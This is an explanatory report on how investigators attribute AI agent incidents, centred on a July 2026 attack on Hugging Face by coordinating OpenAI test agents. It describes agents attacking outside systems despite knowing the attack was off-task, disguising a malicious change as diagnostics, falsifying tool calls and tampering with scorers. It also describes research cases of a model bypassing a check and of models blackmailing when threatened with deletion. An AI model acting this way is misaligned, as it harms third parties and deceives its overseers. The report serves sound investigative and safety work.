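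A developer, or somebody who had tampered with the training data, could also plant an instruction during training by teaching a model to behave in a certain way under particular conditions. The instruction would then not appear in any prompt, message or document from the run, so the seven checks could all miss it. There is some evidence against this in the Hugging Face case. Wijk and colleagues understand that nobody built the research model specifically to demonstrate dangerous behaviour, and the agents consistently tied the attack to the test in their reasoning. To rule out a planted instruction with more confidence, an investigator would need to examine the training data and the rules that OpenAI used to reward the model.

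## Analysing transcripts with AI and re-running the agents

Checking a run for hidden instructions requires reading its transcript, and a large incident produces far too much text for people to read. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. OpenAI redacted some of the figures, but if we assume an average of two million tokens, the set came to 2.6 billion tokens, or roughly two billion English words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read it all.

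Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, so they left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimate that this used $400,000 of free API credits (prepaid use of the model) from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI also raised their speed limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At the assumed transcript length, one pass through every transcript would take 65 minutes at the lower limit and less than seven at the higher one.

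Wijk and colleagues made twelve such passes, each for a different kind of behaviour, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers' time then became the limiting factor. Two of the passes covered large joint projects and team structures, the subjects closest to the question of coordination, and the researchers did not have time to read or use much of the output from either.

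### Classifying, sampling and checking

A workable procedure starts with a question that has a definite answer for each passage. "Does somebody other than the agent ask for something here that was not part of the task?" can usually be answered from the text, while "Was this agent manipulated?" is too vague. The exact wording can greatly affect the result. When Wijk and colleagues looked for agents interested in tampering with their own transcripts, a classifier with a narrow definition found at least 20%. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

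An AI model then applies the question to every passage. In each pass, GPT-5.6 Sol read one stretch of transcript at a time and listed the entries that showed the behaviour, with an explanation, a category and a rating from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, went back to the transcripts where necessary, and wrote its conclusions. Pointing to particular entries is important because it lets a person read the original text instead of relying on the summary.

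Investigators should read random samples of both the passages the model flagged and those it didn't. In an invented example, a model flags 400 of 20,000 passages. Investigators read 100 of the flagged passages and find that 60 are genuine, which suggests about 240 genuine cases among the 400. They also read 300 of the other 19,600 and find 3 genuine cases that the model missed. That is 1%, which suggests about 196 missed cases, so the model found only about 55% of the genuine cases. This estimate is very uncertain, because the 95% Wilson interval for 3 in 300 runs from 0.3% to 2.9%, which means the model could have found anywhere from 30% to 78%.

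A random sample of transcripts would almost certainly miss a single human order. The investigator can instead test the classifier by inserting invented human orders into copies of 50 transcripts and counting how many it flags. If it flags 45 of them but none of the real transcripts, that is fairly good evidence that the real ones contain no human orders.

The last step is to give the same passages to a second model, preferably from another developer, without showing it the first model's answers. People then settle the disagreements. The overlap helps to estimate how many cases both models missed. Suppose the first model finds 80 genuine cases and the second finds 70, with 56 in common. The second model found 70% of the first model's cases (56/80). If it also found 70% of all cases, there are 100 in total (70/0.7). The two models found 94 between them, so they missed about 6. The true number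 missed is probably higher, since both models are likely to have trouble with the same passages.

### Errors by the AI analysts

Some of the errors that Wijk and colleagues describe went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, asked to look for anything interesting, made many claims that did not hold up, though it also found some real conflicts between agents. Wijk and colleagues expect that other errors remain. They think a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of those they found.

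Repeating the count will usually reveal missing data and invented differences. Charitable readings are harder to catch because every fact in them may be correct. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had passed off the malicious change to a Hugging Face repository as network diagnostics, and GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When Wijk and colleagues had another analysis agent review the case, it replied that the first account might have *overstated* the concern, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

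Wijk and colleagues worry that, because of this bias, their analysts' summaries may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. Some of their findings are much less vulnerable to this problem than others. The figure of 1,200 agents on the board is close to the number of transcripts that OpenAI found with a simple text search. The figure of 700 attackers and the list of eleven main coordinators both depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's classification, and the list required much more judgement.

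### An analyst that took part in the attack

About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model later used to analyse the attack. Wijk and colleagues point out that this model had cooperated extensively with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and that reading the transcripts could have made it more inclined to collude with those agents. The researchers did not notice the model lying, but are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

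Even without deliberate deception, another copy of the same model that later reads about the attack may accept an excuse that seemed reasonable to the agent at the time. If so, asking a second copy adds little, as the case of the malicious change suggests. Wijk and colleagues used a different model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to sort messages by project, but it came from the same developer.

Hugging Face ended up using a more independent model for its analysis, largely by accident. It first tried to analyse its log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish them from an attacker's. (Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble until OpenAI turned the cyber safeguards off for them.) Hugging Face then used its own computers to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model,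 meaning that anybody can download and run it. The model reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. The analysis took hours rather than days, and no stolen credentials left the company.

GLM-5.2 had no known part in the attack, but Hugging Face could not have been sure of this at the time, since it thought the attacker might be using an open-weight model. Its disclosure gave no error rate for the analysis.

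An open-weight model could also have provided the second analysis of OpenAI's transcripts. It can run on OpenAI's own systems, so confidentiality need not prevent its use. Having both models and then people label a few hundred passages about deception would show whether GPT-5.6 Sol was consistently more lenient.

### How accurate is automated attribution?

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, annotated with the agent responsible and the decisive step. The best of three automated methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and even OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, then among the strongest reasoning models, were not good enough for practical use.

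Those models are long out of date, so the figures are a starting point for the field but a poor guide to 2026 models. But long records still cause trouble for newer methods such as *DCFA*.

The Hugging Face investigation provides some newer measurements, though none is a benchmark score. They come from real records much messier than a test set, and from tasks that Wijk and colleagues could at least partly check.

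| Task for the AI analysts in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Find the exact action that wrote a message, in the nearly complete set of transcripts | 93 of 100 found |
| Find the writers of 15 messages about the attack, in the first, partial set | 3 found; OpenAI's closer search found 6 |
| Find agents that considered alerting a person | 10 flagged, of which 3 to 6 were genuine |
| Find transcripts with falsified tool calls | 96 found, with several known cases missed |
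| Reconstruct the messages on the board from the transcripts | About 110,000, compared with roughly 70,000 messages and files in the copy of the board |

The analysts did best when they had a particular message to look for and nearly all the transcripts to search. They were less reliable at deciding whether a kind of behaviour had occurred. Wijk and colleagues think much of the excess in the last row came from messages that agents had tried and failed to post.

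None of these results measures how well an AI analyst can tell *why* an agent acted, because nobody has a list of true causes to check its answers against. An investigator is better off running an experiment to find out whether a message caused an action, and not only whether the agent read and used it.

### Replaying a run

A replay restarts an agent from a recorded point with one input changed. It has six steps.

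1. Decide what counts as the same action. For the missing file in the earlier example, this could be any command that deletes the file of old orders.
2. Go back to a point just before the agent read the message in question. At a later point, the agent's own reasoning might already mention the message, so removing it would leave traces.
3. Restore what the agent had at that point, including its context, tools and files.
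4. Run it many times with nothing changed, to see how often the action recurs.
5. Remove the message, or replace it with a harmless one, and run the agent the same number of times.
6. Compare the rates, with an interval for each.

Investigators need to repeat each replay because a model's output is partly random. The same agent with the same note may delete the file in one run and leave it alone in the next, so they can conclude almost nothing from a single replay.

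In the example, the first agent's task was to free disk space, and the second agent left a note asking for the file to be removed. Suppose investigators replay the first agent 50 times in each of four conditions. The counts are invented, and the intervals come from Wilson's formula.

| Condition | Runs that deleted the file | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–90% |
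| Note removed | 9 of 50 | 18% | 10–31% |
| Note replaced with one on another subject | 10 of 50 | 20% | 11–33% |
| Note kept, task changed to listing large files | 2 of 50 | 4% | 1–13% |

The note raised the deletion rate by 64 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 46 to 76 (Newcombe's method, combining the two Wilson intervals). The third condition shows that the request mattered, since a different note from the same agent had hardly any effect. The fourth shows that the employee's task mattered too. The agent usually deleted the file when it had both the task and the note, and usually didn't when either was missing, so the human instruction and the other agent's message were both causes.

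The same figures can be used to estimate whether the note caused the original deletion. At most 18 in every 100 runs would have deleted the file without the note, compared with 82 in 100 with it. So at least 64 of those 82 deletions, or 78%, would not have happened without the note, before allowing for sampling error. This is much more useful than knowing only that the agent read the note, but there is still some chance that it would have deleted the file anyway.

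A replay cannot identify who wrote the note. If an employee had typed it under the second agent's name, every number in the table could be the same. The investigator still has to trace the note to its writer before calling the incident coordination between machines.

Fifty runs per condition are enough here because the effect is large. If the rates had been 60% and 50%, the 10-point difference would have had a margin of error of about 19 points, and the investigator would have needed nearly 400 runs per condition for a good chance of detecting it. Effects on rare actions are also hard to detect. If the agent deletes the file in only one of 50 unchanged runs, removing the note can lower the rate only slightly.

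When there are too many messages to test each one, the investigator can first look for the part of the transcript where the action became likely. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a forum post on this kind of research, suggests something like a binary search. For a transcript of 400 steps, the investigator replays from step 200. If the action is still rare, the important change probably came later, so the next replay starts from step 300. About nine halvings narrow the search to a single step, if the action became likely at one point rather than gradually.

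### When a replay misleads

Removing one message may have no effect even though messages of that kind caused the action. By the afternoon of July 11, most of the traffic on OpenAI's message board was about the attack on Hugging Face. An agent that joined the attack then might still have joined with any one message removed. The forum post warns about such interactions, where a factor seems irrelevant until the experimenter removes another with it. It would make sense to remove all the messages about the attack together, and then perhaps to try an empty board.

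The agents' environment may also have changed since the incident. An investigator can restore saved files, but not always the live services that the agents used. Hugging Face has closed the flaws that the agents exploited, and nobody should let agents attack it again for an experiment. The forum post suggests that a language model could simulate the replies from outside services. That may be good enough to test whether an agent would attempt the attack, but it is less suitable for finding out what the agent would do after a particular server replied, because the simulated reply could change the agent's behaviour.

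Other agents are also part of the surroundings, and they are harder to restore. During the attack, hundreds of agents were reading and answering one another. If the investigator replays one of them with a frozen copy of the board, any questions it asks will go unanswered. The replay can show how the agent responded to what was already on the board, but not how a long exchange would have gone. To study the exchange, someone would have to restart the whole group many times, and each restart would count as only one observation.

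Models may also notice that a situation is artificial, which can make them behave better or worse. The forum post cites work by Lindner and colleagues on Gemini models that recognised a test for a particular bad action and took the action on purpose. In the Hugging Face case, the agents already knew they were taking a test, so a replay inside ExploitGym would preserve that condition. A replay of the missing-file case would differ from the original, because the original agent was doing ordinary work.

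### Model forensics

The forum post uses the term "model forensics" for research into why a model took a harmful action. It distinguishes a mistake, in which the system did not realise it was causing harm, from misalignment, in which it knowingly violated the user's intent. The related paper, *Model Incrimination*, builds six test environments in which models behave in worrying ways. For each one, the investigators first read the chain of thought for possible explanations, then change the environment to test the explanations' predictions.

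In one case, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software library and then save its work. The library already contained many errors that the check would catch, so the check blocked the model from saving. The model could either fix all the errors or bypass the check, which would violate its instructions. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, and often wrote in its reasoning that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

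The evidence that the model tended to avoid effort is quite good. It took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort. It also never advised leaving the errors alone when asked about the situation as an outside observer, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the task.

It is less clear whether the model knew that it was going against the user's wishes. The investigators let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting that a model with something to hide would choose to show less more often after taking the shortcut. They never observed this. But the model may have recognised the test, found the choice confusing or been unwilling to go as far as a cover-up, and *Model Incrimination* acknowledges that such alternatives limit confidence in its findings. Conclusions about a model's motives can't be checked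 against a known answer, so the paper relies on agreement between independent experiments.

Another experiment in the forum post is closer to the question of human instruction. Hopman and colleagues studied models that blackmailed people when threatened with deletion. The prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When the researchers removed this instruction, the blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%. A sentence written by a person had caused most of the blackmail without asking for it, so an investigator who searched the prompt only for an order to blackmail would have missed it.

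Macar and colleagues found that the sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it blackmailed. Someone who had only read the reasoning might well have concluded that self-preservation was the motive.

The post lists ten alarming behaviours, chosen because they turned out to have more innocent explanations, so the list does not show how often alarming behaviour is innocent. In the Hugging Face case, several agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but continued anyway. This looks like misalignment by the post's definition, but the agents' written reasoning would still be a hypothesis to test.

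### The hundredfold drop

Nobody outside OpenAI could run such tests on the main model from the Hugging Face attack, because the company had withdrawn it. OpenAI still has the model in restricted storage, so it could allow a controlled replay.

GPT-5.6 Sol was available, and OpenAI had supplied 122 transcripts from Sol agents that used the board. Investigators could replay those runs to learn what drew Sol agents to the board. They would learn much less about the research model, whose training in persistence and collaboration is what they would want to test.

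OpenAI did run an experiment of its own, in which its public harness and system prompt reduced the rate of break-ins during ExploitGym, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. If the figures are right, this is good evidence that the agents' conditions had a causal effect. But OpenAI changed the harness and the system prompt together, so the result does not show which of them was responsible. OpenAI's report also identifies the harness inconsistently, as ChatGPT's in one place and as that of Codex, its coding product, in another.

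OpenAI gives neither the number of runs nor the models it tested. A factor this large takes many runs to establish. Suppose that 40% of runs led to a break-in under the original conditions. If investigators then saw none in 50 runs with the public harness and prompt, the upper limit of the Wilson interval would be 7.1%, and they could claim only a fivefold drop. To support a hundredfold drop, they would need about 960 runs with no break-ins.

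Running each prompt in both the original harness and the public harness, four conditions in all, would separate the effects of the two changes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used a broader version of this approach. It varied twelve features of an agent's environment and estimated how much each affected the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. Six were "strategic" features, such as a conflict with the operators or a threat to shut the model down, which should matter if the model is trying to protect itself or gain resources. The other six were unrelated to those goals. The same method could test a message from another agent and an instruction from a person as separate features.

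OpenAI also had some of the data for a natural experiment, because it gave the July agents different limits on how much reasoning they could do. It found that agents with higher limits were more likely to take part in the message board. If OpenAI set the limits without regard to the task, the higher limits probably caused some of the extra participation, but the result does not show how. An agent that works for longer has more time to come across the board, and it may also become more willing to use it. Showing every agent the board at the start, and varying only the limit, would help to separate these two explanations.

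## Weighing the evidence and stating a finding

An investigator who has traced messages, searched login records and replayed a few runs may end up with results that point in different directions. Bayes' rule is one way to combine them. Each explanation *H* starts with a probability, called its prior. The investigator multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence *E* would be if that explanation were true, and divides by the total so that the results add up to one:

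*P*(*H*ᵢ | *E*) = *P*(*H*ᵢ) *P*(*E* | *H*ᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ *P*(*H*ⱼ) *P*(*E* | *H*ⱼ)

### Two pieces of evidence

In an invented case, several agents have broken into a company's customer database. The investigator considers three explanations: a human operator directed the agents, the agents coordinated on their own, or they acted alike without coordinating. The agents' notes mention one another by name, and a search of the login records found no human operator.

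| Explanation | Prior | Agents name one another | No operator login found | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 7% |
| Emergent coordination | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.2565 | 88% |
| Parallel behaviour | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.01425 | 5% |

The products add up to 0.29075, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The 0.5 is used because an operator might or might not have told the agents to work together. The 0.1 means that the search would miss an operator one time in ten. The 0.95 is below 1 because the investigator might mistake an unrelated login, such as one for routine maintenance, for an operator's.

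Based on the names alone, the probabilities would be 41% for an operator, 56% for coordination and 3% for parallel behaviour. The names nearly rule out parallel behaviour, but they are only 1.8 times as probable under coordination as under an operator (0.9/0.5). The empty login search distinguishes those two explanations much more strongly, because it is 9.5 times as probable under coordination as under an operator (0.95/0.1).

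The result therefore depends heavily on the login records. Suppose they turn out to cover only half the sessions. If there was an operator, there is now a 50% chance that the records include the relevant session, where the search would miss it one time in ten, and a 50% chance that they don't, where the search is bound to miss it:

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55

With 0.55 in place of 0.1, the products are 0.11, 0.2565 and 0.01425, and the results are about 29%, 67% and 4%. (Strictly, the other two likelihoods should rise to 0.975, because half the records contain fewer unrelated logins, but this changes the results by only about half a percentage point.)

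People can also reasonably disagree about the priors. A colleague might start at 80% for the operator and 10% for each alternative. If the records covered every session, the colleague would finish at 31% for the operator and 66% for coordination, so both investigators would consider coordination the most probable explanation. If half the sessions were missing, the colleague would finish at 71% for the operator and the first investigator at 29%. Looking for the missing records would therefore help them more than arguing about priors.

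### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. Suppose the login log also records every command an operator types, and the investigator finds no commands either. Treating this as new evidence with the same likelihoods would wrongly cut the operator's probability from 7% to under 1%.

But if the log always records a session either completely or not at all, then when no login appears in the log, no commands will appear either, so their absence adds no evidence. The right number to multiply by is the probability of the second item given both the explanation and the first item. Here that is 1 for all three explanations, so the results stay at 7%, 88% and 5%. With only half the sessions on record, the same mistake would lower the operator's probability from 29% to 19%.

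The percentages also hold only if one of the investigator's three explanations is correct. A fourth explanation, a planted instruction that agents passed to one another, could make both pieces of evidence about as probable as emergent coordination does. If the investigator split coordination's prior evenly between the two, each would end up at about 44%, and the investigator could tell them apart only by examining the documents that the agents had read.

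The investigator can estimate some likelihoods from replays and others from tests of how complete the records are. The rest are judgements, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest values the investigator would defend, and to report the range. Reporting "67% to 88%, depending on the missing logins" is more honest than reporting 88%, and it lets the reader see which records matter.

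### Likelihood and confidence

Investigators of computer intrusions have long had to state uncertain conclusions in public. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan describe attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty, not one that simply succeeds or fails. Investigators reduce it on three levels, which are tactical (how the intrusion worked), operational (what kind of attack it was) and strategic (who was responsible, and why). Rid and Buchanan also stress that investigators must test their conclusions rigorously and communicate them carefully.

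Intelligence Community Directive 203, which US intelligence agencies follow, defines "likely" as a 55–80% probability and "very likely" as 80–95%. On that scale, coordination would be "very likely" with the full login records and "likely" with half of them. Britain's scale uses slightly different terms and ranges, so a finding should include the scale it uses.

Analysts also rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it. Under Directive 203, they must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. An investigator might calculate that coordination was very likely but have low confidence in that judgement because they never checked whether the login records were complete. Organisations can also agree on a judgement but differ in their confidence. In January 2017,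 the CIA and FBI had high confidence that the Russian government had tried to help Donald Trump's election chances, while the NSA had moderate confidence.

These practices work well for incidents with agents, but the usual clues to an attacker's identity do not. A 2018 guide to cyber attribution from the US Director of National Intelligence lists an attacker's habits, infrastructure, malware and intent among the main indicators. An agent's habits may identify its model, but thousands of customers may be using that model. Its infrastructure may belong to strangers, as the rented sandbox did in the Hugging Face attack, and the agent can write new tools for each job. Intent can also mislead, since an agent may attack a company just to pass a test.

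Investigators can read an agent's written reasoning and replay its runs, which they can't do with a human intruder. But written reasoning can lead them to state a motive too confidently. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during cyber tests, apparently because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude had written.

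Replays had helped to change the assessment. When investigators edited one model's transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had called off its attack after realising that its target was real, but in most replays it carried on. In a case like this, investigators could state with high confidence that the agent *wrote* that it was in a simulation, but they would need much more evidence to state that it attacked *because* it believed so.

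### A model finding

The table gives a finding on each of the four questions for the Hugging Face attack of July 11 to 13. The findings are illustrative, and no official body has issued them.

| Question | Finding | Confidence | Missing records | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which machine? | Almost certainly OpenAI's test sandboxes, partly through a rented sandbox that agents had taken over | High | A published match, action by action, between the transcripts and Hugging Face's logs | Many logged actions that match no transcript |
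| Which model and runs? | Very likely about 700 runs, most on OpenAI's research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol | High for the models, moderate for the count | Activity erased by container resets; any runs that OpenAI's search missed | Transcripts of another model taking part; a human recount with a very different total |
| Which instruction? | The test task set the goal but ruled out this method. The plan to attack very likely came from the agents' own exchanges | Moderate | Messages on outside services; the source of some assignments | An influential message that no agent wrote; a planted instruction in a document |
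| Which person? | People at OpenAI designed and launched the test. It is very unlikely that anybody ordered the attack | Moderate | An outside review of console and login records; the training data | A console entry in which a person directs the attack |

Confidence on the last question is only moderate because most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which would probably face more serious legal trouble if an employee had ordered a break-in at another company than if a test had got out of control.

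In a public statement, the finding on instructions might read:

> Agents very likely planned and organised the attack among themselves, without an order from a person. Confidence in this judgement is moderate because OpenAI selected the transcripts and no outside investigator has published a review of its operator consoles.

Combining the four rows into a single confidence level would be a mistake. The evidence about the machines is stronger than the evidence about people, so a combined "high" would make the claim about people look better supported than it is.

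### The investigation at OpenAI

Readers of such a finding also need to know what the investigators were allowed to see. On July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, METR proposed that independent researchers lead investigations into the worst incidents, or at least review them in depth. As The Decoder reports, METR wanted the researchers to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

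The next day, OpenAI agreed to a much smaller scope than METR had proposed. Wijk and colleagues had seven questions to answer, including what instructions the agents had received and whether the agents had collaborated. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement left out whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI also set the period covered, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the later break-in to its own infrastructure.

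OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report contained over 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

Some critics called the team too small and the scope far too narrow. They objected that the investigators could not run the main model and had to rely on another model that had taken part in the attack. They also doubted that an investigation could be independent if the company could redact the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back. One proposed remedy was access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents under its own legal powers.

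The course of the investigation gives the critics a good argument. OpenAI had originally planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, and they got nearly complete transcripts only because it invited them back twice. OpenAI deserves credit for cooperating, but a less willing company could have kept to the original terms and still called the result an independent investigation.

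Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent. They also disclose that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected their judgement calls while they drafted the report and negotiated redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but readers have some reason to trust the counts and quoted messages more than the report's emphasis and tone, which the team also edited after hearing from OpenAI.

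Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can form their own views and see which evaluators are any good. She thinks the Hugging Face report came fairly close to this standard, and that a careful reader's interpretation of it is "about as good as mine". That seems to overstate how well readers can interpret the report. They can judge whether the published evidence supports the conclusions, but they can't see the transcripts, the prompts for the AI analysts or the code. They have to trust the choice of extracts, and AI analysts made much of the first selection.

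The restrictions weaken the finding that nobody ordered the attack much more than the finding that the agents coordinated. Collaboration between agents was one of the seven questions, and thousands of messages document it. None of the questions was directly about whether a person had steered the agents during their runs. The question about instructions came closest, but the investigators could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves.

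### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic agreed to an investigation on broader terms, covering four incidents in which Claude models got into outside systems, including one from January that Anthropic had just found. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* dates the announcement to September 9. The table compares METR's July proposal with the two investigations.

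| METR's proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only | Not mentioned in Anthropic's summary of the terms |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, nearly all from July 7 to 13 | Broad access, including transcripts from outside the incident dates |
| Staff interviews | Nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Search the training data | Origins in training out of scope | Not mentioned in the summary |
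| Weeks or months | Six days | Eight weeks, which the two sides can extend |

METR does not appear to have published any findings from this inquiry by November 5, although November 4 marked eight weeks since the announcement. The inquiry may have started later or needed an extension. On November 5 METR published work on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that this is separate from the inquiry into the break-ins.

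The terms for publishing such work changed quickly during the autumn. In a Reuters report carried in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports.

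Ten days later, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, including those on incidents. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly. It is unclear whether these terms also apply to the September inquiry.

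Customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information remain off limits. The exclusion of privileged information could matter a great deal after an incident, because companies often put lawyers in charge of internal investigations, which may make the notes of staff interviews privileged.

There is some evidence that METR will publish conclusions a company dislikes. Anthropic had the right to veto Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks had been low in July, but said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR also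 concluded that Anthropic's public report understated how much its progress was accelerating. This came weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market listing.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company's redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it needs their permission to do this work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires independence and rules out evaluators that hold equity in the company they assess. An evaluator can meet that requirement and still have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

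Until METR publishes its findings, the main account of the four incidents is Anthropic's own. Anthropic reports that no Claude model tried to coordinate with another agent. This is plausible, but one incident deserves a closer look because four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company. All four runs had the same task, and the company's name resembled that of the fictional target, which would explain why they attacked the same company without coordinating. METR could test this explanation by checking whether any of the four runs had read something that another had written.

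Anthropic's wider search for incidents is not conclusive, because it could have missed agents that coordinated without going online. The search covered about 481 million transcripts, but Anthropic first narrowed them to those with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses.

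## Records and identities to have in place beforehand

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to search transcripts to learn which agent wrote each message on the board. Login records from OpenAI's package store would not have identified the agents, because many research workloads shared a credential until early July. Sharing a credential makes a model's network actions harder to attribute, and OpenAI lists poor attribution among the risks that its controls were meant to address.

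### One credential for many runs

The agents that built the first message board in May used the shared credential OpenAI had given them for downloading software packages. The credential also let them leave files in the store, so they did not need to break into anything. The store's login records would have attributed a note, a reply to it and an ordinary download to the same user.

Suppose OpenAI had instead issued a separate credential to each run, and the store had logged it with every read and write. The note of May 12 would have led straight to the run that wrote it, and the next day's log would have identified the runs that opened it. A search for files that one run had uploaded and an unrelated run had read might well have found the board within days, without anybody reading a message. (The search would have to leave out ordinary packages, which many runs download for good reasons.)

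Separate credentials would also have helped on June 26, when agents used the shared credential as a step toward administrator access and created two administrator accounts within about 20 minutes. Separate credentials would have tied each account to a run, though they would not have fixed the flaw.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6, before the main board began, but this did not give every run its own identity. On July 9, agents obtained anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year, and a login with one of these tokens does not show who logged in.

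If agents share their credentials, as they did with their Hugging Face credentials, a separate credential no longer identifies the run that used it. One remedy is for the harness to keep a secret key outside the agent's container and sign each request with it, so that a copied credential is useless without the key. An agent that breaks out of its container might still reach the key, so keeping the key on another machine is safer.

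### A token that names two parties

A credential can also record whom an agent acts for. In the earlier example of Dana's five agents, agent E cancelled 200 orders through Dana's account. The order database could not have distinguished the agent from Dana, so it would have recorded the cancellations as Dana's. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues call this impersonation in the internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693).

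The alternative is delegation, in which E keeps its own identity and acts as Dana's representative. E would present a token, a small signed file that tells the database who is asking and what they may do. An invented one might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login-service",
  "aud": "order-database",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-E-run-4471" },
  "scope": "orders.read orders.update",
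  "exp": 1793802660
}
```

The first "sub" identifies the person represented, and "act" identifies the agent acting for her. The other fields give the service that issued the token, the system that should accept it, the permitted actions and the expiry time. With this token, the database could have recorded that run 4471 of agent E cancelled the orders for Dana. It could also have refused the cancellations if the company had made cancelling a separate permission.

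When one agent passes work to another, the token can record the whole chain. If agent A had called agent B to fetch the list of unpaid orders, B's token would name Dana as the person represented and B as the current actor, with A nested inside as an earlier actor. Jones and colleagues describe the nested names as a history trail. A service must ignore them when it decides whether to allow a request, so they are mainly useful to someone reconstructing the events later.

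Agent C would not appear in any of these tokens, although its note proposed the cancellation, because it gave E no authority and only left text that E read. A delegation chain records who passed permission to whom, but the idea for an action may have come from elsewhere, so an investigator needs the messages as well as the tokens.

The standard also leaves gaps that matter for agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to classify types of actor. A token can contain the name "agent-E-run-4471", but a reader has to infer from the name that this is a program and not a person. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the lack of common rules among companies for preserving and checking a chain through several exchanges. It proposes six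 ways to do this, some of which disclose only part of the chain. Both documents are drafts, so an investigator can't yet expect to find such chains in practice.

### Agent identifiers and signed requests

Other proposals would give agents identities that third parties can check. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) suggests three linked tokens: one for the user, one that describes the agent, and one that records what the user has authorised it to do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses ways to tie an agent's actions to a person or company that can be held accountable for them.

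For agents that browse the web, engineers have mostly turned to signed requests. The agent's operator signs parts of each request with a private key and publishes the matching public key, so a website can check that the request came from that operator and that nobody changed the signed parts on the way. The standard is HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), which OpenAI has used for its ChatGPT agent since 2025.

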